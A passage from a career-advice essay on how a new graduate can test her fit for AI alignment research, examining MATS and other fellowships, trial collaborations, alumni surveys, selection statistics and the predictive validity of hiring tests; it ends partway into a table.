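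| MATS, January–April 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week, Berkeley or London | $19,200, plus housing, travel and weekday meals | Several stages over about three months |
| Anthropic fellowship, May and July 2026 cohorts | 4 months, 40 hours a week | $3,850 a week | References, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion |
| Paid trial at an organisation | Varies, from days to months | Agreed with the employer | Usually a late stage of hiring |

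LASR Labs runs a similar fellowship, in which three or four people work under one experienced researcher for 13 weeks. The programme is organised around submitting a paper. The graduate could compare herself with teammates at her own level, though it would be harder to tell who contributed what. Having a paper to submit may also leave the team little room to abandon a failing idea, which is one of the decisions she most needs to practise. Cambridge ERA:AI runs a paid ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, UK, with one technical and two governance tracks.

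During a paid trial, an organisation has a strong reason to judge a candidate carefully, because it has to decide whether to pay for more of their work. But it is judging them for one job, so an organisation that needs a fast engineer this year may turn down someone who would become a good researcher.

The part-time programmes compare well with full-time fellowships for testing fit alone. A 12-week fellowship at 40 hours a week takes nearly as many hours as four SPAR projects at 10 hours a week, and each project could have a different mentor. A fellowship makes more sense once she is fairly confident about the direction and wants the training too. She should probably still take a funded place if she gets one before then, because it would pay $1,600 a week, more than most tests of fit.

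### Who can afford a trial

The trial collaborations that are easiest to enter mostly don't pay. *Mentor*, a 2025 listing for SPAR's mentors, describes SPAR as a volunteer programme. When AI Safety Camp had the money, it offered stipends of $1,000 for team members and $1,500 for research leads if they said it would help their work. When funds ran short, it planned to pay leads first, then members in low-income countries, then everyone else. Three months at 10 hours a week is about 130 hours, so someone who could otherwise earn $20 an hour gives up about $2,600.

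In MATS's 2024 survey, 30% of the alumni who answered said they would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The other 70% presumably needed or wanted some pay. The survey covered only alumni, so it missed anyone who couldn't afford to take part.

Full-time fellowships pay participants, but someone with a job has to leave it or negotiate a long absence, with no promise of work afterwards. MATS covers housing and travel, and will consider remote participation for people with family obligations, depending mostly on the mentor. In exceptional cases it accepts a commitment of 20 hours a week, with a proportionally smaller stipend. It provides J-1 visas for the United States, where people who need one must take part full-time, but offers no visa support for London. Anthropic's posting for the 2026 cohorts required fellows to have work authorisation in the United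 States, the UK or Canada and to live there during the fellowship, and it offered no visa sponsorship. *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, a listing for a nine-week programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offered $10,000 and free housing but no visas.

Money also affects what a trial can show. Someone who has to do her 10 hours late in the evening after a day's work will look slower and more forgetful than a student with a free summer. She should tell the mentor this at the start and ask them to judge her progress per hour rather than per week. She may learn more from one well-supervised month than from three months she can barely fit in.

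### What alumni say and do

MATS has published the most about what its alumni go on to do. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they have the wrong aims), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. During or since the programme, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

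The newer figures look similar. MATS said in January 2026 that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, an analysis of several MATS cohorts, includes an opt-in survey of 123 alumni, most of whom work at AI safety organisations.

For several reasons, these numbers can't show that MATS is good at finding out who suits alignment research.

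MATS admitted people who had already shown ability and a strong interest in the field, and many of them might have ended up in it anyway. When MATS asked about publications, 78% of respondents thought that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but they were guessing, and most of them liked the programme. A better check would follow the applicants who only just missed a place. If 60% of them worked in AI safety a few years later, the programme could be credited with at most about 20 percentage points of the 80%.

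The results also depend on who answered. The 2024 survey had 72 respondents from an estimated 157 alumni, and 56 of them (78%) were doing alignment work. If none of the other 85 alumni were, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them were, it would be 90%. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The survey of 123 has the same weakness, since its respondents chose to take part.

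Even a perfect count of alumni careers wouldn't show whether the work suited them. People can stay in a field that suits them badly, particularly if it pays well and their friends work there. A programme that tested fit well would also persuade some people to leave, so a retention rate of 80% could mean that it chose its fellows well or that it rarely advises anyone to stop. Researchers studying fit would have to ask fellows which direction they expect to suit them, both before the programme and at the end, and then check how those who switched got on.

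Alumni don't mainly credit their success to discovering fit either, but to things that help someone get a job whether or not it is the right one. The 123 respondents most often credited connections and a stronger résumé, ahead of direct skill development. The order differed in the 2024 survey, which asked how MATS had helped alumni in hiring rounds: 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers recognise.

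There is much less evidence on people who left or changed direction, and it consists mostly of quotations from the 2024 survey. One former scholar was a postdoc on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful. A third said the experience had been slightly negative and had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, then added "but maybe a realization for the better?" A fourth would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was a good one. These people learned something about their fit, but only some of it was about research. The stress of living on short-term grants, for example, came from working conditions that a salaried job could fix.

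If the 80% figure applies to all of the 500 or so researchers MATS has supported, about 100 of them do something else. Someone testing her fit would learn more from what those 100 tried, who supervised them and why they stopped than from another count of those who stayed.

The end of the 12 weeks is a natural time to stop, but few people do. MATS reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and that it accepts about 80% of those who apply for it. If both figures describe the same cohorts and nearly everyone accepted goes on, about 94% applied. Some of the other 6% must have had jobs or degrees to go to. Continuing is the easy choice after three months with a mentor, a salary and new friends, so the graduate should decide before she starts what would make her stop.

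Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows have joined it full-time. Being hired is better evidence of fit than a survey answer, because the company saw the fellows' work for four months before choosing to employ them. However, it shows fit with only one employer, and Anthropic may have had no suitable post for some of the fellows who didn't join.

### Agreeing a trial and ending it

The large programmes set their own dates and deliverables. For an informal month, she has to propose them herself, and one paragraph is enough:

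> I'd like to spend 10 hours a week for four weeks testing whether mentioning a wrong answer is enough to make a model adopt it. I'd need about an hour of your time a week. Either of us can stop after any meeting, and the project ends on 31 July unless we both want to continue. At the end, could you tell me how I compared with other newcomers you've worked with at choosing experiments, finding my own mistakes and getting results? I'm deciding between empirical work and theory, so "worse than most" would be a useful answer.

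The project is small enough for her to finish during the trial. Because the trial has an end date, neither side has to reject the other to end it. Without one, a polite mentor might let it drag on for months. AI Safety Camp similarly advises teams not to commit to anything beyond the official end, and to carry on afterwards if they work well together. If the work might lead to a paper, she and the mentor should also agree who would be an author if she left halfway.

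She asks for the comparison at the start so the mentor knows what to watch for and can decline to give one. Asking early also makes the final conversation less awkward, because the mentor already expects to be asked for a verdict on her.

Most mentors will still be kind. "Do you think I should continue?" invites encouragement, and a mentor who wants help with their own project has an extra reason to give it. She will get franker answers to questions that a kind person can't answer with praise alone:

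- Of the people you've supervised at this stage, how many were better at this than I am, and how many people is that out of?
- If you could fund one of us for three months, would you choose me?
- Which of my decisions would you have been most worried about if you hadn't been there to change it?
- If you couldn't supervise me again, what would you tell me to try next?

She should ask these questions separately from any request for a reference, because a mentor who is about to recommend her will find it harder to list her weaknesses. Some people are more candid in writing, or when talking to a third person who passes the answer on.

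A mentor's ranking of a new researcher is of little use to her unless she knows who else was ranked. If the mentor puts her fourth out of six and the other five were MATS fellows, she is doing well for a newcomer, because those five had already passed a hard selection. If the mentor has supervised only two people before her, she can learn almost nothing from being ranked second out of three. Even a mentor with perfect judgment can only compare her with people they have seen, and how well mentors' ratings predict later research is a separate question.

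A mentor's offer to continue is often stronger evidence of fit than praise, because continuing takes up the mentor's own time. Declining isn't necessarily evidence of poor fit, since a grant may have ended or a paper may be due. The mentee should ask whether the mentor would have continued with more time.

She should also review the trial halfway through. If the mentor has cancelled both meetings by the end of week 2, she can end the trial politely, write "no evidence" in her log and use the remaining 20 hours to start with somebody else. If the meetings have gone well but she dreads the work between them, she should tell the mentor, who may be able to give her a different part of the project for the last two weeks. That would show whether she dislikes the direction or only the task she was given.

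## Applications and work tests

The people who select applicants for a fellowship or research team may have seen hundreds of candidates, far more than most mentors have supervised. The graduate can get their decision for a few hours of work, but it usually comes without reasons, so she has to work out how much a yes or a no should change her plan.

### The tasks and their hours

Most processes begin with a form and add harder tasks for the people who advance.

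| Task | Time | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| MATS form, summer 2026 | 1–2 hours | Describes her background and motivation, and answers short questions |
| MATS reasoning test, winter 2027 | 20 minutes | Solves numerical, probabilistic and spatial problems |
| MATS coding assessment, winter 2027 | 3–5 hours | Shows that she can implement technical work |
| "Megastream" take-home, summer 2026 | 5 hours | Solves a research-engineering problem |
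| Anthropic take-home for performance engineers | 4 hours, later 2 | Makes a program run faster on a simulated chip |
| Nanda's task | About 12 hours, at most 20 | Investigates an interpretability problem of her choice |

The megastream is a group of mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere who share one application. Other MATS mentors set their own questions, and most streams (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) hold interviews near the end of the application process. MATS also runs a residency. Applications are open until 31 October, and MATS will invite shortlisted applicants to an interview or a paid work test in December.

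Nanda's task is the closest to a research project, and it leads to a much longer test. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) describes a planned round in which about 32 applicants would enter a five-week online exploration phase and about eight would continue to the 12-week fellowship. Those who went no further would still have five weeks of evidence about whether the work suited them.

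She can try some tasks without applying. Hume explains how Anthropic's performance-engineering test works in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, and Anthropic has released the original test for anyone to attempt. The score is the number of clock cycles the program needs, so lower is better, and the best result any candidate achieved in two hours was roughly 1,790. That candidate used an AI model heavily, and Hume doesn't give a typical score, so a newcomer who finishes far above 1,790 learns little about her ability. She will still find out whether she enjoys this kind of engineering, though it is only a small part of empirical alignment research.

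### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

*MATS fellow selection* (2026) is an unusually detailed account of how one programme chose among its applicants. It consists of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026, including the survey of 123 alumni described earlier. Its provenance is uncertain because it names no author and isn't on MATS's own website. Its author evidently had access to internal application records and writes of "our composite", so it probably came from someone at MATS or working with it. The notes on method mention a "CLAUDE.md" file, which people use to give instructions to Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system may have done much of the analysis.

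MATS's public pages give the same number of fellows as the analysis, mention a research-taste assessment, and put the share of applicants selected at about 4–7%, but they don't confirm the detailed results. The analysis also contains some inconsistencies. It gives the number of empirical applicants at the last stage as either 638 or 791, depending on the page. It also says that the applicants whom mentors chose did visibly better on a policy writing test, but its table gives both groups an average of 3.2. The tables are more trustworthy than the commentary, though their figures are best treated as approximate.

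According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied to MATS. A language model screened the applications and scored the 1,991 that passed against a set of criteria. For empirical applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The score decided most of the places at the last stage, where people applied to particular streams. The overview gives a figure of about 600 people at this stage, which seems to cover only the empirical track. The detailed count across all tracks is 804. Mentors ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made 126 offers.

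| Where the application ended | Applicants | Who had judged it by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last stage | 1,399 | A language model, for the most part |
| Last stage, without an invitation | 285 | Mentors, from the written application |
| After an invitation to a work test or interview | 330 | Mentors, often with a test or interview to go on |
| On the waiting list | 63 | At least one stream that had ranked the applicant |
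| With an offer | 126 | At least one stream that had ranked the applicant |

About two-thirds of the people who got no offer never reached a mentor. If the graduate is one of them, she hasn't had the expert judgment she applied to get. If she ends up on the waiting list, at least one stream was interested in working with her and she just missed a place, which is good evidence of fit. She should therefore find out how far she got before interpreting a rejection. MATS has a dashboard where applicants can check their status.

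### The research-taste test

Many of the empirical streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. Graders scored each answer and placed it in one of four tiers. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares 393 applicants' results with the mentors' choices.

| Result | Takers | Share ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
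| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misuse of AI | 24 | 12% |

The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.57 to 0.69), where guessing would give 0.5. The application score had an AUC of 0.62 for the same people, and a timed coding test had an AUC of 0.61 in a somewhat larger group.

With an AUC of 0.63, the scores of ranked and unranked takers overlap a lot. Ranked takers averaged 54.2 points and the others 50.4. More than half of the top tier went unranked, and almost half of the ranked takers had only met expectations. A top-tier result is a reason for encouragement, but takers in the middle learn almost nothing from their result.

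These figures measure agreement with the people who select fellows, not the fellows' later research performance. The analysis couldn't compare scores with performance because the fellowship hadn't yet evaluated its summer 2026 fellows. If graders and mentors both overrate people who write confidently, for example, the test scores will match the mentors' judgments even though both are wrong. The next section covers whether selection scores predict performance.

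Even the agreement between scores and rankings is hard to interpret. The analysis suggests that mentors discounted the high scores of people flagged for using AI, which implies that they could see the results. If so, the scores may have influenced the rankings, and the AUC would overstate how well the test matches mentors' independent judgment. Including the flagged takers probably lowers the AUC a little, because most of them scored high and went unranked. Takers also had stronger applications than the people who didn't take the test. Streams ranked 26% of takers and 11% of the others, so the percentages in the table would be too optimistic for a typical applicant.

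Scores on the assessments were barely correlated. The taste test had a correlation of only 0.03 with the application score. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 (95% interval about −0.17 to 0.26) between the application score and the megastream's take-home, among the 87 people who completed it. Everyone in that group had already passed the earlier selection, which tends to weaken a correlation, so the correlation might be higher across all applicants. But a person who does badly on one of these tests shouldn't assume she would do badly on the others.

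### What a rejection says

Suppose that a quarter of applicants to a programme like MATS would become strong researchers, and that 14% of that quarter get offers, compared with 2.7% of the rest. All three figures are assumptions, chosen so that the number of offers is close to the real one.

Of 2,200 applicants, 550 would become strong researchers, and 77 of these get offers. The other 1,650 get about 45 offers. An offer therefore raises an applicant's chance of becoming a strong researcher from 25% to about 63% (77 of 122). A rejection lowers it only to about 23%, because 473 of the 2,078 rejected applicants would also have become strong researchers.

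Better judgment would make little difference, because the programme has far too few places. A perfect selector with 122 places would still turn away 428 of the 550 strong applicants, and a rejection would lower the chance that an applicant is strong to about 21%.

An application is therefore like the second test in the earlier theory example, which rarely changed the graduate's estimate but changed it a lot when it did. If she needed a chance above 50% to change her plan, only an offer could lead her to change it. An application can still be worth making for a one-in-18 chance of a large update, particularly since the offer comes with a funded place. But if she decides in advance to give up after a rejection, she will probably give up whether or not she is suited to the work, because rejection is the most likely result either way.

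She should also take into account the stages she passed. Suppose that 330 of the strong applicants and 470 of the others reach the last stage. Then 41% of the people at that stage are strong, and those rejected there still have a 37% chance of being strong, compared with 16% for people rejected earlier. So a mentor's rejection in the final round may feel worse than an early one, but it leaves her with a higher estimate of her chance of being strong than she had before she applied.

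A late rejection tells her more than an early one about what went wrong, because a mentor may have read her work closely. The mentor's comments are often more useful than the decision. If a mentor writes that her proposed experiment couldn't distinguish between two explanations, she can look for the same mistake in the log of her sycophancy project. If she finds it there too, she has something specific to practise, and a second test can show whether she has improved. But a comment like "We needed someone who already knew this codebase" is almost no evidence about her fit for research.

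Even a close look by one group of mentors doesn't settle the question. The megastream turned down 80 people after they completed its take-home, but about 23 of them were still ranked by at least one stream. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that, among people who had trained with Nanda, the central screen rejected 14 and passed nine. Streams ranked eight of the 14 and five of the nine, almost the same proportion. The numbers are small, and some of the rankings may come from Nanda's separate selection process, but the screen did turn away people whom experienced mentors wanted.

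Several rejections are stronger evidence when the judges decide independently. With the assumed rates above, five independent rejections would lower her chance from 25% to about 15%. But five programmes that read the same CV and essay aren't independent, since a badly explained project would count against her each time. Three researchers who each see a different piece of her work and name the same weakness would tell her more, especially if she had tried to fix it between reviews.

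MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times. In the selection analysis, returning applicants did better than first-timers, mostly by clearing the earlier stages. They may have improved, or the weaker applicants may have stopped applying.

Two successful applicants have described how unpredictable the process was for them. One answered questions from 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them, then accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer (*My experience applying to MATS 6.0*). The other got a place in OpenAI's stream for autumn 2026 with no machine learning experience on their résumé (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*). Accounts by people who got in don't show how often this happens, but they are a good reason not to rule oneself out before applying.

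The graduate can learn a little more from each application by treating it as a test. Before submitting, she can write down how far she expects to get and save a copy of her answers to show a researcher if the programme sends no comments. MATS lets people apply to several tracks in the same round, so she could try both empirical work and theory. An offer from one and an early rejection from the other would be some evidence about which suits her better, although she is much more likely to get no offer from either.

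### Using AI in a work test

The 24 people flagged for misusing AI in the research-taste test averaged 64.2 points, almost exactly the top tier's average. Streams ranked only three of them, about the same share as in the bottom tier. Misusing AI therefore seems to have hurt their chances. It also meant that they couldn't learn about their own fit from the test, because the score measured how well a language model could evaluate a research direction, not how well they could.

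Applicants who submit a model's answers to a work test could be misled more about their own fit if nobody catches them. A newcomer who does this and is ranked in the top tier may conclude that she has good research taste. She might then turn down an engineering job that suits her and spend months on projects that depend on a skill she has never tested.

Tests differ on whether applicants may use AI. MATS forbids using language models for any part of an application unless a test or form permits it, and may disqualify applicants who break this rule. Anthropic also generally asks candidates to complete take-homes without AI unless told otherwise, but Hume's test allows it because engineers use AI on the job. Nanda encourages applicants to use language models because he wants to see how they would do research with the tools they'd really have.

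Allowing AI in a work test keeps it realistic only while people can still add something to what the model does. According to Hume, by May 2025 over half of the candidates for Anthropic's performance-engineering test would have done better by handing the whole task to the company's coding agent. He made the test harder, but Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human result within the two-hour limit. Hume didn't want to ban AI, so he replaced the task with puzzles in a tiny, very unusual programming language. Early results looked promising because scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' previous work. But the puzzles resemble the job less than the original test did, so a candidate could do well on them and be rightly hired without learning much about whether she would like the work. Models released since Hume wrote may also be able to solve the puzzles.

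When a work test allows AI, the graduate can check what she added as she does in her own projects, by rerunning the task with the model alone afterwards, if the employer permits it. If the model does as well alone as they did together, a high score is no reason to raise her estimate of her fit, though she should still accept a good offer.

Many people use AI on the application form too. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants whose text it checked. On the most widely answered question, streams ranked 5.1% of the people whose answers were flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. This doesn't show that AI text caused the lower rate, because weaker applicants may have used it more. The tool also makes mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI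 only to correct their English. The safest approach under MATS's rules is for her to write and edit her answers without a language model, and to keep her notes and drafts in case anyone asks how she wrote them.

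## How well early results predict later performance

Mentors and selection panels judge how good the graduate is now, but she wants to know how good she would be in a few years. Psychologists have studied a similar question for about a century by comparing people's scores on hiring tests with their later job performance. The closest evidence from alignment research covers a few hundred MATS fellows over a few months and is much harder to interpret.

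### What hiring tests predict

Work samples, in which an applicant does a piece of the job, long had the best record of any hiring method. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on 19 methods and reported a correlation of 0.54 between work samples and later job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, reanalysed the evidence and lowered most of the estimates, including the one for work samples, which fell to 0.33. Structured interviews, in which interviewers rate each candidate's answers against traits chosen in advance, had the highest correlation, at 0.42.

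| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

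The last column shows how much the correlation varies between workplaces. Structured interviews predict performance best on average, but some are barely better than an informal conversation. Work samples are more consistent, which is useful for someone who designs her own test and can't check how well it predicts.

Job tryouts, in which the employer watches someone do the job for a while, are the method most like a trial collaboration, but they are missing from the table. Schmidt and Hunter reported a correlation of 0.44 for them. Sackett and colleagues lacked the information to revise that figure, but most of the other figures fell, so 0.44 is probably too high as well.

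### Why the estimates fell

Sackett and colleagues are best known for criticizing how earlier researchers corrected for range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when a study includes only people who already passed a selection process. That criticism explains much of the fall in validity estimates for interviews and ability tests, but not the fall for work samples.

If an employer tests all its applicants and hires the half with the highest scores, it never sees how the other half would have performed. The scores of the people it hires also vary less, with a standard deviation only 0.60 times that of all applicants. A test that has a correlation of 0.33 with job performance among all applicants would then have a correlation of only about 0.21 among the people hired. Researchers who know how much the spread of scores has narrowed can reverse this calculation and recover the 0.33.

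In most hiring studies, however, researchers give a new test to current employees, whom the company chose in some other way, perhaps by reading CVs. If that older method correlates at 0.5 with the new test, the employees' test scores will be 0.90 times as spread out as the applicants', even at a company that hired just 30% of them, so there is very little to correct.

Earlier researchers often measured the bunching of scores in a few studies of applicants, then corrected all their studies by the same amount. For structured interviews, the correction came from 14 of the 245 studies and raised the estimate from 0.37 to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues removed this correction and averaged the result with a newer set of studies to get 0.42. For ability tests, the old correction assumed that employees' scores were 0.67 times as spread out as applicants'. In a later set of 264 similar studies, the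 figure was 0.94.

Neither paper corrected the work-sample figure for range restriction. The figure fell because Sackett and colleagues replaced the old evidence, which they trace to a 1974 review, with a 2005 analysis of 54 studies and about 10,500 workers. The average correlation in those studies was 0.26, which the 2005 analysis raised to 0.33 to correct for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker typically correlate at about 0.5 to 0.6, and less for complex jobs. So 0.33 estimates how well a work sample correlates with performance itself, while its correlation with one supervisor's rating is about 0.26.

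Other psychologists think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little. The dispute hardly matters for work samples, because the largest correction Sackett and colleagues consider plausible for studies of current employees would raise the correlation only from 0.33 to 0.36.

A bigger doubt is how well these figures apply to the graduate. The studies mostly cover ordinary jobs, and 80,000 Hours points out that they predict performance over only the next couple of years, so longer forecasts are probably worse. Schmidt and Hunter note that employers can use work samples only with people who already know the job or have trained for it. The graduate is still learning the job, so 0.33 is probably too high for a two-week test of alignment research.

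### Coding scores and mentors' ratings

The best-known result about MATS fellows concerns CodeSignal, a timed programming test that applicants took in three earlier cohorts (7.0, 8.0 and 9.0). MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, part of the selection analysis of uncertain authorship described earlier, compares applicants' coding scores with whether they were admitted, and fellows' scores with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

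| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentor rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants with high coding scores were much more likely to get a place, but mentors in the programme rated them no higher than fellows with lower scores. The analysis calls this a robust finding and recommends dropping the test as a score in selection.

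With 70 fellows, a correlation is uncertain by about 0.24 in either direction, so each cohort is too small to rule out a modest positive relation on its own. Pooling the three gives a correlation of roughly −0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.23 to 0.05. Among people who had already got into MATS, coding scores were close to useless for predicting mentors' ratings, so a fellow who scored lower than her peers has no reason to worry about it.

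It would be a mistake to conclude that the test is useless for applicants too.

### Why a useful test can look useless

Suppose coding skill and research judgment are unrelated among applicants, and each correlates at 0.33 with later performance. A programme adds the two scores and admits the top tenth. Among the people it admits, the correlation between coding skill and later performance falls to about 0.08.

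Some of the fall is ordinary range restriction, since few admitted people code badly. The rest comes from selecting on two traits at once. An applicant with a mediocre coding score needs excellent judgment to get in, while a brilliant coder needs less. The two traits were unrelated among applicants, but among the fellows they have a correlation of about −0.7. The weaker coders have better judgment, so they perform nearly as well as the stronger ones.

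If judgment matters more than coding, with correlations of 0.5 and 0.33 respectively, the result among fellows is about −0.02. A test that helps the programme choose among applicants would then look slightly harmful in the data on fellows. The pooled MATS figure of −0.09 is consistent with this, but also with a test that predicts nothing.

Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment". Fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). This could be a result of selection, if strong programmers could get in with less commitment to the mission than weak ones needed. But strong programmers may also have been less committed among the applicants.

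The same problem affects the overall application score, which barely correlated with results on the megastream's take-home. The coding score's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but the interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.36. MATS warns of severe range restriction here.

A programme could get a clearer answer by admitting a few people regardless of their scores, or by tracking the applicants it rejects. Programmes that admit most of their applicants get some of the same benefit without planning to. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports results from one such programme, a fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group. The group interviewed 22 to 40 people per round and admitted about 15. In the two spring rounds it admitted most interviewees, so range restriction should have been mild.

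The Yale result is still weak evidence that application scores don't work. If a score with a correlation of 0.33 were used to pick 15 people out of 22, the correlation among those admitted would still be about 0.24. But the two spring rounds had only about 30 fellows in total, and with so few people, 0.24 is hard to distinguish from zero. One reader of the post replied that people may also select themselves before they apply, which narrows the range of applicants before anyone is scored. Alignment research probably has this problem too, since few people who dislike abstract thinking spend months reading about alignment before trying it.

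If the graduate has not yet passed a selection process, a very poor result on a basic skill may still be a warning, because the studies of fellows include hardly anyone who did that badly. Once she has been selected, small differences in that skill are almost useless for predicting her later performance.

### What the ratings measure

A test can't predict performance well if the measure of performance is poor. MATS has at least three measures of its fellows' performance: mentors' ratings, reviewers' scores for a written research plan, and later publications.

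Mentors rate each fellow on four qualities, but their ratings mostly reflect one overall opinion. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor explains 60–69% of the variance in the four ratings, depending on the cohort. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation, it would be between about 0.47 and 0.59. A fellow whom a mentor rates highly for research execution therefore usually gets a high rating for AI safety knowledge as well.

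A halo effect occurs when a good overall impression raises a person's ratings on everything. The MATS analysis attributes its result to this effect, but the data would look the same if some fellows really were better at all four things. Having two people rate each fellow without conferring would help separate these explanations. If both rated a fellow strong on execution and weak on knowledge, the difference would probably be real. Some fellows did get more than one evaluation, but the analysis averages these instead of comparing them.

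Either way, a test of one skill may look worse than it is when compared with these ratings. A coding test could accurately predict who writes reliable code and still fail to predict a mentor's overall opinion. The graduate therefore has another reason to ask her mentor to rank her skills against each other, rather than rely on high marks for one of them.

The other measures don't settle the question, because they correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those ratings with scores for the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. The correlations were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. Plan scores were also almost uncorrelated with whether fellows later published (−0.03 to 0.08).

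Mentors' ratings and reviewers' plan scores may correlate weakly, at about 0.13 on average, because mentors and reviewers look for different things. For example, a plan can describe important work that its author would carry out badly. Or both measures may be very noisy. If they were correlated only because each tracked research performance, and both tracked it equally well, each would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with performance. A test with a true correlation of 0.33 with performance would then have a correlation of about 0.12 with mentors' ratings, even before any range restriction.

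Disagreement between mentors and reviewers is normal, so a fellow who does well with one and badly with the other should not assume that the harsher judgment is correct.

Mentors' average ratings are also a poor guide to whether a programme is choosing better people. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that average ratings stayed between 7.0 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, although MATS changed how it selected fellows. The changes may have made no difference, or mentors may rate fellows against others in the same cohort, which would keep the average the same even if the fellows improved.

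### What did predict success at MATS

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, the skills listed in the application and, for the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together these features explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The accompanying text says they explained less than 25%, which contradicts the table's figures for 8.0 and 9.0.

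All three figures overstate how well the formula predicts, because it was tested on the same people it was fitted to. The overstatement is large because each cohort had only 55 to 67 people. A formula with nine features fitted to 55 people will explain about 17% of the variance on average even if the features are random numbers. If the analysis used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others, as its notes suggest, the usual adjustment reduces the variance explained to zero for cohort 7.0, about 23% for 8.0 and 12% for 9.0. The last two correspond to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.34, similar to those of the better hiring tests.

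Most of the useful information seems to come from people who read the application closely. For the later two cohorts, reviewers scored applicants on research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* finds that these four scores alone explained 16% and 18% of the variance in mentors' ratings, or about 12% in each cohort after the same adjustment. A language model had also sorted applicants' skills into "familiar", "applied" and "expert", but the number of skills at each level explained only 5% and 6%, little more than expected by chance. The newer automated system uses these levels in a more complicated way, so the comparison isn't a fair test of it, but it does suggest that the graduate would learn more from an experienced researcher's opinion of her past work than from counting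 the skills on her CV.

The publication record was the most consistent signal. MATS recommends keeping it for that reason, though reviewers scored it in only two cohorts. It was also the strongest predictor of whether fellows went on to publish, according to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. The models there reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but these were also measured on the same people used to fit the models. One cohort had only 21 people, and its interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97.

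People who have published before can be expected to publish again, since they know how to write a paper, may have co-authors waiting, and in some cases may arrive with a project half done. Publishing is also easier in some research directions than in others. A newcomer without a paper therefore can't tell from this result whether she lacks ability or has only lacked the chance. Finishing and publishing one small project would make her more like the people who did well, but nobody knows how much of their advantage came from having published and how much from the traits that led them to publish.

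References were less useful for predicting performance than one might hope. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. Those with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, against 7.31 for the rest. Those with a reference from an academic in machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others. It also finds that knowing whether a fellow had a safety reference did not improve predictions based on the reviewers' four scores. The graduate would do better to choose a referee by how closely they have watched her work than by where they work.

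### From a correlation to a belief

Suppose the graduate takes a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.33 with later performance. She scores one standard deviation above average, ahead of about 84% of test-takers. If she had no reason beforehand to think she was better or worse than the others, how good should she now expect to be?

If scores and performance both follow a normal curve, the best estimate of her performance is the correlation times her score, or 0.33 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation around that estimate is √(1 − 0.33²), or about 0.94, compared with 1 before the test. Her chance of being above average is Φ(0.33/0.94), or 64%. The top tenth starts 1.28 standard deviations above average, so her chance of reaching it is 1 − Φ((1.28 − 0.33)/0.94), or 16%.

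| Score | Above average, one test | Top tenth, one test | Above average, same score on four tests | Top tenth, same score on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
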